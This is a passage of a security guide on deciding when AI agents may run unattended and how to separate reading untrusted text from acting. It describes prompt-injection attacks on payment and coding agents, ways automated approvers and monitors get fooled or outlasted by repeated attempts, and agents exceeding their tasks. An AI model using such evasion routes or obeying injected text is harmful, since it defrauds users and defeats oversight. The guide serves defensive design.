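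It is best to decide before testing which results will prevent a launch. If a marker causes a serious effect even once, removing the tool or permission that made the effect possible is the more reliable fix. Rewording the prompt until that marker fails is a poor remedy because the next attacker will use different words.

The operator should repeat the test whenever the model, prompt, tools or settings change. A newer model is not always safer. The blogger cozypet, quoting Anthropic's system card, reports that within 100 attempts attackers succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 6.0 per cent against the older Opus 4.7. Where the provider allows it, fixing the exact model version prevents the model from changing unnoticed. The test set should keep attacks that worked in earlier tests, to catch old faults that return, and add new attacks written for the current version.

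## Deciding whether a job may run unattended

A launch test estimates how often an agent will follow injected text. Whether to run the job unattended depends more on what the agent could do when that happens, which the operator can work out before building anything.

### Four lists

The operator first lists every source of text the agent will read (the same entry points a launch test covers) and notes who can write to each. A source is only as trustworthy as the least trusted person whose text ends up in it. If employees paste customers' emails into a company wiki, the wiki is untrusted input even though no outsider can edit it.

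The next list covers every kind of data the agent can read, whether or not the job needs it. It includes the keys and settings on the agent's machine, which most of the attacks on GitHub agents stole.

The list of effects should be based on the agent's tools and credentials rather than its written instructions, which, like Lemkin's ban on changes, don't enforce anything. Cline's maintainers would probably have listed comments on issues and missed the shared cache, so it helps to check what else each credential allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there. The operator should therefore record who is entitled to request each effect.

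Finally, the operator records whether each effect can be undone, by whom and until when. A maintainer can correct a wrong label in seconds. She can delete a comment, but people may already have read it or followed its link. The owner of a leaked key can replace it, but nobody can make leaked mail private again. Someone must also notice an effect in time to undo it. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare intrusion.

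The operator then works out the worst that an attacker who controlled the model could do with the listed data and effects. If that result is tolerable and reversible, the job may run unattended. If not, the operator can remove a source, some data or an effect, or require approval for the dangerous effect. Some jobs don't need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

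The agencies also advise classifying each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood should matter little when strangers can start the job as often as they like.

### What the published rules permit

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
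- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers changes such as deleting a file.

One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that is allowed to change production systems with little human involvement because the company filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. Another agent browses the open web and fills in forms, but it runs in a sandbox with no logged-in accounts and little private information.

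In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (posting as simonw, 2025) objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as "safe". An agent with both can do harm even without access to private data. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious results of prompt injection, and says that it does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that satisfies the rule therefore still needs the worst-case check.

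AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four scopes, with a meeting scheduler as the example:

| Scope | What the scheduler does |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person asks for free times, and the agent only reports them |
| 2 | The agent proposes a meeting, and a person approves the invitation |
| 3 | A person asks for a meeting, and the agent sends the invitation itself |
| 4 | The agent reads in some meeting notes that people agreed to meet again, and sends an invitation that nobody requested |

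AWS describes Scopes 1 to 3 of its matrix as human-initiated, so any agent that starts on a trigger belongs in Scope 4. Those agents need the strongest controls, including anomaly detection and automated containment. But the matrix combines who starts a run with how much the agent can change, so a nightly job that only writes a summary ends up in the same scope as one that pays bills. This makes the matrix little help in choosing between unattended jobs.

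The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the strictest advice, which is to limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, partly because the field is immature. Test results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and their logs are often too long and repetitive to review easily. Until tests and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

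### Whether the agencies' advice is too strict

Much of the work people want agents to do involves private mail, customer accounts or production code, so a ban on sensitive tasks would rule out most of it. Meta acknowledges that even its more permissive rule is a poor fit for some highly sought-after uses, such as background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an Adobe team whose agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. A wrong price on a public page could be expensive. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, research agents work overnight.

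However, in both cases the agents work unattended but deliver pull requests, which wait for an engineer's review. The agencies' guidance allows this arrangement, since it permits high-impact actions with prior human approval. The examples also come from the vendor's announcement, which doesn't include how often the agents failed.

The agencies list outgoing network connections among the actions that should have a human checkpoint. A nightly job that fetches web pages can't wait for approval of each connection, so approving a fixed list of destinations in advance would be a reasonable substitute.

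The incidents so far support the agencies' position on jobs where one agent both reads strangers' text and can cause irreversible harm. For other jobs, it makes more sense to judge whether the job is "low-risk" by what the agent can do without approval than by the subject of its work. An agent that drafts replies to customers handles sensitive material, but it can do little damage if it has no way to send anything.

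### Approval fatigue and fewer questions

Asking a person to approve every action works poorly even when someone is there to answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and the company's August figure was 97 per cent. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so these rates don't prove that people are careless.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose might refuse more often. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing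 for automated approval.

People may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. In the same company's data, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposed but 3 per cent of individual requests. Some users may have rejected a plan because they disliked it, though, and not because they were paying more attention.

This is a reason to hold only irreversible actions for approval and let the rest proceed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The software also needs a rule for when nobody answers a request. Jing's system treats an unanswered request as a refusal after a fixed time.

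An approval should apply only to the exact action the person saw. An early version of Jing's system let an agent get a file approved, change the file and then run it. He fixed this by making the system check the file again just before it runs and accept each approval only once.

Another option is to review actions in batches, as engineers do with pull requests that agents prepare overnight. This suits actions that can wait. Reviewers may still tire during a long batch and pay as little attention to the later items as they would to the later prompts in a long series. An operator can check for this by occasionally adding an obviously wrong item that can't take effect and seeing whether the reviewer catches it.

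### Automated approvers

An automated approver is a program that allows or blocks each action in place of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project run without a check. A language model classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and tool results because they may contain injected text.

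After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, auto mode prompts the user. In an unattended run nobody can answer, so the program stops. Operators also have to turn on auto mode for these runs. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, but runs without a user interface still started in manual mode.

Several groups have measured how often automated approvers make mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran tests for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into coding sessions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* covers an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid harmful behaviour inside a project's own tools and compared Claude Code's auto mode with Caper, an approver they built. *Parallax*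 (2026) tested how often another approver blocked legitimate work.

| Approver | Test | Harm let through | Harmless work blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One clearly dangerous command per session | 86.4% | Not given | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% | Not given | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its task; 10,000 real tool calls | 17% | 0.4% | Anthropic |
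| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not given | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 7% | Not given | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 128 ambiguous infrastructure scenarios | 81% | Not given | Machine Heart |
| Auto mode, run with other companies' models | Harm hidden in project tools | 62.7% of tasks | 3.9% | Wu and colleagues |
| Caper | Harm hidden in project tools | 7.8% of tasks | 1.0% | Wu and colleagues |
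| Jing's policy gate and sandbox | 117 disguised dangerous commands; 54 normal tasks | 7.7% | 11.1% | Jing |
| Parallax | 50 legitimate actions | Not tested here | 0% by default, 36% at maximum security | *Parallax* |

Auto mode did much better than the human testers on clearly dangerous commands. Adding the testers' judgment would have helped very little, because they caught only six commands that auto mode missed.

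The classifier did much worse when the danger was ambiguous or hidden. In the ambiguous scenarios, many risky changes were file edits, which are never passed to the classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined from its own staff's sessions, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. In an unattended run, the operator's standing instructions may be the only evidence of consent. A vague instruction such as "keep the issue tracker tidy" makes this mistake more likely.

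Wu and colleagues' test shows the limits of judging a command by its text. A command to build a project looks the same whether the project's build file deletes temporary files or the source code. Caper first runs the command in a sandbox without network access and records what changes. A model then compares those changes with the task, and Caper keeps them or restores the earlier state. When the researchers used Caper in place of the classifier inside Claude Code, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent. They did not test attackers who adapt to Caper, for example by delaying the harm until after the trial run. A trial run also cannot undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a payment.

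An automated approver is also less effective against an agent that keeps trying. If the approver missed 7 per cent of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, an agent that kept proposing such actions would get one approved before its third refusal in about 20 per cent of runs.

Stricter control can block legitimate work. Jing's system blocked 6 of 54 normal tasks. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 22 per cent. All six refusals came from the sandbox, partly because it blocked work in a temporary folder that his policy rules allowed. The sandbox also provided much of the security. Without it, 30.8 per cent of the disguised commands got through.

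Jing, working alone, tested his own system on one Windows computer. The 7.7 per cent figure depends on a simulation of the sandbox. When he ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 7.6 per cent took effect, but they were not the attacks the simulation had predicted.

An automated approver is therefore a useful extra check on actions whose failure the operator could tolerate. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions.

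### Three jobs

The table applies the four lists and the published rules to three jobs. It assumes that the digest and triage jobs hold only the secrets they need to run, and that the agent can't read them.

| | Nightly web digest | Public issue triage | Invoice inbox that can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write the input | Anyone who can publish on the listed sites | Anyone with a GitHub account | Anyone who can email the address |
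| Data the agent can read | The list of sites | Public issues and code | Invoices, correspondence, bank details |
| Effects | Web requests; one message to a fixed channel | One of seven labels; a public comment | Payments; replies to suppliers |
| Can they be undone? | Mostly | Mostly | Often not |
| Rule of Two | Passes | Passes | Needs supervision |
| AWS matrix | Scope 4 | Scope 4 | Scope 4 |
| Six agencies' advice | Fits | Probably fits | Payments need prior human approval |
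| Decision | Run unattended | Run unattended | Prepare payments unattended, but hold them for approval |

The worst likely result of the digest is a false story or a malicious link in a message that colleagues trust. Software can remove links to unlisted sites, but a false story may still get through, so the message should be labeled as an automatic summary. Glean's *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents*, written for customers of its workplace agents, recommends using known sites rather than searching the open web in scheduled jobs. The decision would change if someone wanted the digest to include relevant items from her email. The agent would then have all three of Meta's properties, and a web page could contain instructions to put private mail in a web request.

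In issue triage, an attacker could make the agent apply misleading labels or post an offensive comment under the project's name. Maintainers can correct both, but they should not let another job close issues automatically based on these labels. Fixed comment templates would remove most of the risk from comments. The job passes the Rule of Two only if the list of data and effects is complete. If the list missed a route to publishing tokens, like Cline's shared cache, the job would fail. Glean recommends starting scheduled agents in read-only or preview mode, so a maintainer could compare a few weeks of proposed labels with her own before letting the agent apply them.

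The invoice job should not run as a single unattended agent. A criminal can email a convincing false invoice with no injected instructions, and an automated approver might not flag it because the operator told the agent to pay invoices. The agent can still read each invoice, match it to an order and prepare the payment unattended. A person then approves the payments in one daily batch, with new suppliers and changed bank details at the top. If that takes too long, the operator could let ordinary software release small payments that match an existing order and a bank account on file, up to a daily limit. The agent must not be able to change the order, the account or the limit.

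## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

An agent that prepares payments from emailed invoices has to read text from strangers, and some of that text will eventually fool the model. The operator can still set up the surrounding software so that a fooled model cannot release a payment. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give the general rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can guarantee this, so each of their six patterns limits what the agent can do.

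Their most restrictive pattern is the action selector. The model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never receives the result. A customer service chatbot, for example, might be able to send only a link to the customer's last order or to the page for changing a password.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a fixed program that checks every action a model proposes. Injected text may still make the model propose a forbidden action, but the program won't carry it out. This guarantee covers only forbidden actions, so an agent that is allowed to send email can still send a harmful message.

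### A reader with no tools

In this design, one model reads the outside text and has no tools or credentials, and a separate part of the system acts on its output. Willison proposed a version called the "dual LLM" pattern in 2023. A quarantined model processes untrusted text, and a privileged model plans and calls tools without seeing that text. The privileged model receives only the name of a variable, such as "summary 1", and ordinary software inserts the contents when a tool needs them. This works for summarising an email and showing the result to a user, but it fails when the next step depends on what the email says.

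*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the reader may pass the privileged model whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has checked. It may not pass free text, which could contain an instruction. For a bug-fixing agent, the reader turns a stranger's report into a file name, a line number and a type of bug. For a shopping agent, it turns each product review into two numbers, one of which is a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly the review supports the product.

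The researchers built agents for shopping, scheduling and bug fixing this way, and no injection attack succeeded against them. The guarantee depends on software enforcing the list of types and on the reader having no tools. It doesn't cover false information, so a fake review can still earn a product a score of 10.

If the reading part must return one of eight labels, it can pass at most three bits per message to the acting part, since log₂ 8 = 3. A 40-character instruction takes 320 bits at eight bits per character, so an attacker would need 107 messages to send it, and something on the acting side would have to collect the labels and decode them.

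The three-bit limit depends on some details:

- Each message needs its own reader, started afresh. If one reader handles a whole queue, a single message can influence the labels of all the others.
- An error counts as a ninth outcome and raises the limit to about 3.2 bits, unless the software turns errors into one of the eight labels.
- A list of 100 labels can carry 300 bits, and a number with no upper limit can carry any amount. Jacob and colleagues therefore keep lists short, and an operator should also give every number a range.

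Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the idea of using a separate reader for each item to a search for invoices among a company's files. Each reader sees one file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause its reader to misclassify it as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the system treats any other file.

Even a three-bit output can still do damage. If another job deletes every message labelled "spam", an attacker only has to get that label onto a message to have it deleted.

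### A plan fixed before the agent reads outside text

An agent can also choose all its actions in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before opening the calendar, the model plans two tool calls, one to read today's entries and one to email them to the boss's address. Software then makes exactly those calls. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the contents of the email.

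In a more flexible version, the model writes a short program, which can also pass untrusted text to a quarantined model. Both versions guarantee that the agent can take only the planned actions, as long as the original request is trustworthy and the software keeps to the plan. The request is often easy to trust in an unattended job because the instructions are the same on every run, so a developer can write the plan once and review it like any other code.

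*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) uses an invoice to show a limit of this protection. A user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the invoice contains an injected instruction. The agent would have to depart from its plan to obey an instruction to make an extra payment to Mallory or to delete Bob's email afterwards. It could obey an instruction to change the payee to Mallory without departing from the plan, because the planned payment takes its payee from the invoice. An attacker could therefore get the same result by writing Mallory's name in the payee field.

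### Labels that follow data into tool calls

A provenance label is a mark attached to data that records where it came from and so what the agent may use it for. Debenedetti and colleagues added such labels to the fixed plan in CaMeL, a system they introduced in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, CaMeL works in four steps:

1. A privileged model plans the task in advance as a program.
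2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores the value with its label.
4. Before each tool call, a short function written in Python compares the labels with the policy for that tool.

In Dongol's example, the policy could require the payee to come from the user or the company's own records. The name "Mallory" would be labeled as coming from the email, so the interpreter would refuse the payment.

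*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything made from trusted and untrusted parts is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

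FIDES checks these labels before a tool call. It allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and allows data to be sent only if every recipient has permission to read it. The operator can set a separate rule for each part of a call. For example, the rules for a chat message might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body.

One untrusted email in the planner's context would make all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES avoids this by replacing the email with a variable name. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. A quarantined model answers "true" or "false" to whether there is a request, and the planner sees only that answer. If it is "true", the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The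 untrusted text has influenced the planner's choice through one bit, which the operator's policy may allow.

These guarantees hold only if the labels are correct, every relevant tool call passes through the check, and the tools do only what their descriptions say. A label check cannot stop an approved add-on from secretly doing something else, and Qu and colleagues point to a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in the public collection for OpenClaw. *ChainCaps* (2026), which tracks data across several tool servers, has the same weakness. It lets a value lose permissions as it passes through tools but never gain any, and a server with a false description can defeat this rule.

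FIDES controls data that the agent copies into a tool call, but someone who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer a little about the private data that influenced its choices. An attacker can also spoil the result without breaking a rule, for example with an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary.

### Withdrawing tools after an untrusted read

Labelling the whole run is simpler than labelling every value. The agent starts with all its tools, and the software takes away the dangerous ones as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. In the version *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes, the agent can still summarise, classify and extract information. It can also write ordinary files, which the software marks as derived from untrusted text. Until the software clears the agent's context or a separate procedure releases the data, the agent must get approval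 for high-risk actions or do without them.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) applies the same idea to secrets. One example agent reads public documents and a product catalogue and is allowed to post a summary to Slack. Another also looks up employees' salaries, after which it cannot upload anything to the cloud.

The guarantee holds only if the operator has identified every untrusted source and every dangerous tool. The agent must also lose those tools at the first untrusted read, even if nothing looks suspicious. *SafeHarness* (2026) reduces an agent's tools only when it detects an attack, so the agent keeps all of them if it misses one. The marks on files must last into later runs, or an attack like the one on OpenClaw's task file would still work.

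The order of an agent's tasks affects which tools it can use. A nightly agent can update a database and then read its mail, but if it reads the mail first, it loses the database tool before it needs it. An unnecessary read can also make an agent lose a tool it still needs. In tests by Costa and colleagues, an agent requested a list of Slack channels even though the task already named the right one, and the list brought untrusted text into its context.

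### A monitor that holds effects until it has checked them

The designs above require changes to the agent or its tools. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and controls which of its effects get out. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine whose only connections are for files, network requests and the agent's terminal. A monitor outside the machine checks the effects that cross the file and network connections. The agent can't avoid the monitor by writing a script, because the script's effects have to use the same connections.

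The operator's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive that data. The monitor blocks any action that a rule forbids. It allows any other action if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a command, match values from trusted sources, and if the destination may receive the data. A second model or a person must decide on the rest.

Where possible, Kairos holds back an action's effects, as GitHub does with its staged writes, and lets the agent continue. It saves file changes in a copy that only the agent sees. If a web request would change something, Kairos holds it and gives the agent a placeholder reply. When the agent needs the real reply, such as when it fetches a page, the decision to allow or block the request has to be immediate.

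Later steps can reveal the purpose of an earlier one. Suppose an online guide tells a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Legitimate guides also do this, so the monitor holds the change. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send out a private key, and the policy blocks it. This attempt is evidence against the hook, so the second model discards it.

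Kairos guarantees that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never reaches the outside world. Both guarantees hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent, provided that the machine has no other connections, the monitor and its host work correctly, and the company supplying the model does not help the attacker.

Kairos may release the wrong effects. The second model reads the attacker's text as evidence, so the text may persuade it. The monitor recognises sensitive data by matching text, so an agent may get the data through by encoding it. Kairos also doesn't hold the agent's answer to its user, so an EchoLeak-style image link in the answer could leak data if the user's software loaded the image.

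### Attack success and completed work on AgentDojo

AgentDojo contains 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack accounts. This table gives completion rates without attacks because some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information the agent needs, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out. In one, the injected text replaces the bill the agent is supposed to pay.

| Design | Model | Successful attacks | Normal tasks completed | Tested by |
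|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | GPT-4o | 152 | 84% | Costa and colleagues |
| Planner never sees untrusted results | GPT-4o | 0 | 46% | Costa and colleagues |
| Tools withdrawn after an untrusted read | GPT-4o | 0 | 42% | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 0 | 50% | Costa and colleagues |
| No defence | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 82.7% | Hempel and colleagues |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 0.2% | 38.0% | Hempel and colleagues |
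| Kairos, refusing whatever the policy cannot approve | GPT-4.1 | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | Hempel and colleagues |
| Kairos | GPT-4.1 | 2.7% | 85.1% | Hempel and colleagues |

The completion rates for GPT-4o are simple averages across the four kinds of account. The planner that never sees untrusted results best indicates how much a fixed plan would lower the completion rate, because outside text cannot change its plan.

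The zeros exclude some attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successful, 20 when the software withdrew tools and 3 against FIDES. Costa and colleagues examined these cases and excluded them either because the policy had blocked the action or because it allowed the result, such as a harmless Slack message. They also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, whereas an operator has to label data without knowing where the attacks will come from.

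Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest, but in the test by Hempel and colleagues CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. They enforced its security policies with nobody present to approve a blocked action, as in an unattended job, so their figure is the better guide here. CaMeL also uses nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, while Kairos added about 18 per cent in normal runs.

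Kairos has by far the best balance in the table, although there is less evidence for it. The researchers ran each configuration once, and they connected the monitor to AgentDojo's simulated tools rather than testing attacks against the virtual machine. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could adapt. On AutoDojo, a benchmark in which a model rewrites failed injections, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded against Kairos with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, compared with 52.4 per cent without a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports the strongest resistance from CaMeL and another system, ROPE, both of which restrict where the values in a tool call may come from.

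All these agents ran on models that are now old, and newer ones might complete more tasks despite the separation. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed rose from 41 to 68 per cent, because o1 was better at using the variables.

### The invoice inbox, step by step

The invoice job does the same thing with every email, so it doesn't need most of this machinery. A reader with no tools can read each email, and ordinary code can carry out a fixed plan. Suppose a company has 200 approved suppliers, and one of them, Harlow Paper, emails invoice HP-2071 for £1,240.00 against order 551807.

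When the email arrives, a program saves it and its attachment unchanged and starts a new reader for that message alone. The reader cannot open links or see other mail.

**Extracting.** The reader fills in four fields, and the program rejects any value that doesn't fit.

| Field | Allowed values | Most it can carry | How the program uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | One of 200 names, or "unknown" | 7.7 bits | Finds the supplier in the register |
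| Amount | £0.01 to £10,000.00 | 20 bits | Compares it with the order |
| Order number | Six digits | 20 bits | Finds the order |
| Invoice number | Up to 20 capital letters, digits and hyphens | 104 bits | Checks whether the supplier has used it before |

The invoice number is a short piece of free text, which Jacob and colleagues would not allow a reader to pass to a privileged model. Here, no model reads it after extraction. The program only compares it with earlier invoice numbers and shows it to a person as plain text.

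*A2AS* (2025) describes an attack in which hidden text in an invoice makes an assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. Here, a fooled reader has nowhere to put the false number because the form has no field for a bank account. If a supplier really does change banks, an employee calls the supplier on the phone number already on file and updates the register.

**Checking.** The program looks up Harlow Paper in the register and takes the bank account from there. It confirms that order 551807 is open and belongs to Harlow Paper, that at least £1,240.00 of it is unpaid, and that the supplier has not already used HP-2071. If any check fails, the program queues the email for a person rather than passing it to a more powerful agent.

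The program stages the payment as a draft, using the account from the register, the checked amount and a reference it generates itself. The program's credential lets it create drafts but not release them, and the reader has no credential for the payment system.

Once a day, a person compares the draft payments with the original invoices and approves them for release. If the company lets software release small payments, that software should check the order and the daily limit again, because another payment may have used up the balance since the draft was created.

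An injected instruction to pay Mallory will now fail unless Mallory is an approved supplier with an open order. An instruction to forward the company's mail will fail because no component that reads the invoice can send anything.

### Lies that fit the form

An attacker can still write false information in an allowed field. If order 551807 has £3,000 unpaid, an invoice for £3,000 instead of £1,240 will pass every automatic check. The money would go to Harlow Paper, so this mainly helps a dishonest supplier. But an outsider could profit by causing an overpayment, then posing as the customer and asking Harlow Paper to send the refund to his own account. Comparing the amount with a record of delivered goods would catch many false invoices.

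Giving the reader a list of open orders would help an attacker who doesn't know any order numbers, because the attacker could tell the reader to pick one from the list. The reader should therefore copy the number from the invoice, and the program should look it up. The list of suppliers carries less risk, because a supplier's name is usually easy to discover and doesn't get a payment through without a matching order.

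The duplicate check also has two weaknesses. A supplier could send the same invoice again as HP-2071-A, though the remaining balance on the order limits how much the supplier could gain. Someone who knows about an open order could send a false invoice numbered HP-2072 before the real one arrives, and the program would reject the real invoice as a duplicate. A person has to review such rejections, or an attacker could delay a supplier's payment indefinitely.

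Even a harmless-looking field can carry private data. *APPA* (2026) includes a test that hides a confidential token in an invoice's reference number and requires the agent to email a status update about that invoice. *NOMOS* (2026) examines an attack in which an agent makes a $0 transfer and puts the user's scheduled payments in the subject line. The defence checks whether the user has paid the recipient before, so the same transfer to a known recipient would pass. The invoice design avoids this because the reader has no private data beyond the email, and the program writes its own payment reference.

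A correctly completed form doesn't show that the sender was entitled to request the action. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents whose output had to follow a schema, a fixed list of fields and formats. In every attack, untrusted values still reached the fields that authorised an action, and every unauthorised action went ahead. When the source of each value was checked, neither happened in any of 192 cases. In the invoice job, the authority for an action comes from the register and the order.

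The attacker can also try to mislead the person who approves the payment, for example with an invoice number such as URGENT-PAY-TODAY, which fits the allowed format. White text on a white page could give the part that reads a different amount from the one visible on the invoice, so the approver needs to see the original beside the draft.

### Tasks that do not fit a plan or a form

The main objection to these designs is that people want agents for work whose steps they can't predict. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as new information comes in. To pay a bill, for example, an agent can plan from the start to read a file and send money. A defence that forbids any change of plan can therefore score well on AgentDojo without being much use elsewhere.

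Outside text also contains instructions that the agent should follow, such as a request to log in before paying. Li and colleagues built 60 tasks, averaging 7.1 steps, that include such helpful instructions and require replanning. Systems that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, completed far fewer of them. Some injection detectors did no better, because they blocked the helpful instructions along with the malicious ones.

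Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their patterns stop agents from doing arbitrary tasks. They propose building agents for particular jobs, which suits unattended work better than it suits a personal assistant. The operator of a scheduled job has usually decided what it should do before it runs. Sorting issues, preparing invoices and writing a nightly digest can follow a fixed sequence, with a person handling the exceptions.

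Typed answers let an agent make some decisions based on untrusted text. FIDES can check whether an email requests a meeting and add one only if it does, and Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent can choose where in the code to work. But if users need a paragraph to describe a bug, a file name and a line number can't convey it.

Kairos is the strongest option for the remaining tasks because it doesn't need to know the steps in advance. On AgentDyn's tasks, with GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 37.8 to 1.7 per cent and completed 51.7 per cent of normal tasks, compared with 53.3 per cent for an undefended agent. But during attacks it completed 37.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 55.5 per cent without a defence. Most of that loss came from tasks in which the agent had to continue past several held effects, because later steps often needed the real result of an earlier one.

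The adaptive attacks that still got past Kairos targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document. They worked because the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's own. An operator creates the same problem by telling an agent to do whatever customers ask by email. The monitor then needs a separate rule for what a customer may request, and nobody has written such a rule for some jobs.

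## Limiting credentials, tools, network access and shared storage

Every design in the previous section leaves some component able to act. The invoice program holds a credential that creates draft payments, and a coding agent has to run code somewhere. The operator still has to decide whose identity the agent uses, which keys work for it, which tools it can call, which sites it can reach, where its code runs, what it can leave behind for other jobs and how much it can spend. It makes sense to work in that order because an early mistake can defeat a later limit. For example, a strict list of tools does not protect a key that the agent can read and post in an issue.

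### Whose identity the agent uses

AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for the user who made a request from agents that act on their own authority after a schedule, an event or another agent starts them. The user's permissions limit the first kind, but the second kind has no such limit unless the operator sets one.

An agent needs its own account. If it logs in as an employee, it can do everything she can, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the consultancy KloudStax, says in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that an agent should run as itself whether it is working for the business or for one person. Under his rule, when it works for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent may do only what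 both of them are allowed to do.

An agent can be limited to actions that both it and its user are permitted to take. Suppose a support agent may read tickets and issue refunds. When it works for a manager who may also close accounts, it can issue a refund but cannot close an account. When it works for a trainee who may only read tickets, it can only read tickets. In AWS's version, the agent's token contains a signed statement of the user's identity. The service that receives the request checks the signature and then the user's permissions, and the agent never holds the user's password.

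A nightly job that summarises a user's mail cannot ask her to log in while she is asleep, so it usually depends on a refresh token. She grants this token once, and it can obtain new access tokens for a long time. Thakker warns that a refresh token stored beside the agent is itself a long-lived secret. It belongs in a separate component that the agent cannot read.

When a stranger opens an issue, the triage agent acts on the project's authority, even though the stranger decided when it would run and wrote the text it reads. The stranger is not a user in AWS's sense. Thakker would let a ticket-triage agent read the queue but change only routing and labels. For an agent that manages servers, he separates permission to propose a change from permission to apply it.

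Standards for agent identity are unfinished. In October 2026 America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. They call for agents with their own traceable identities and for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term American federal agencies now use for AI.)

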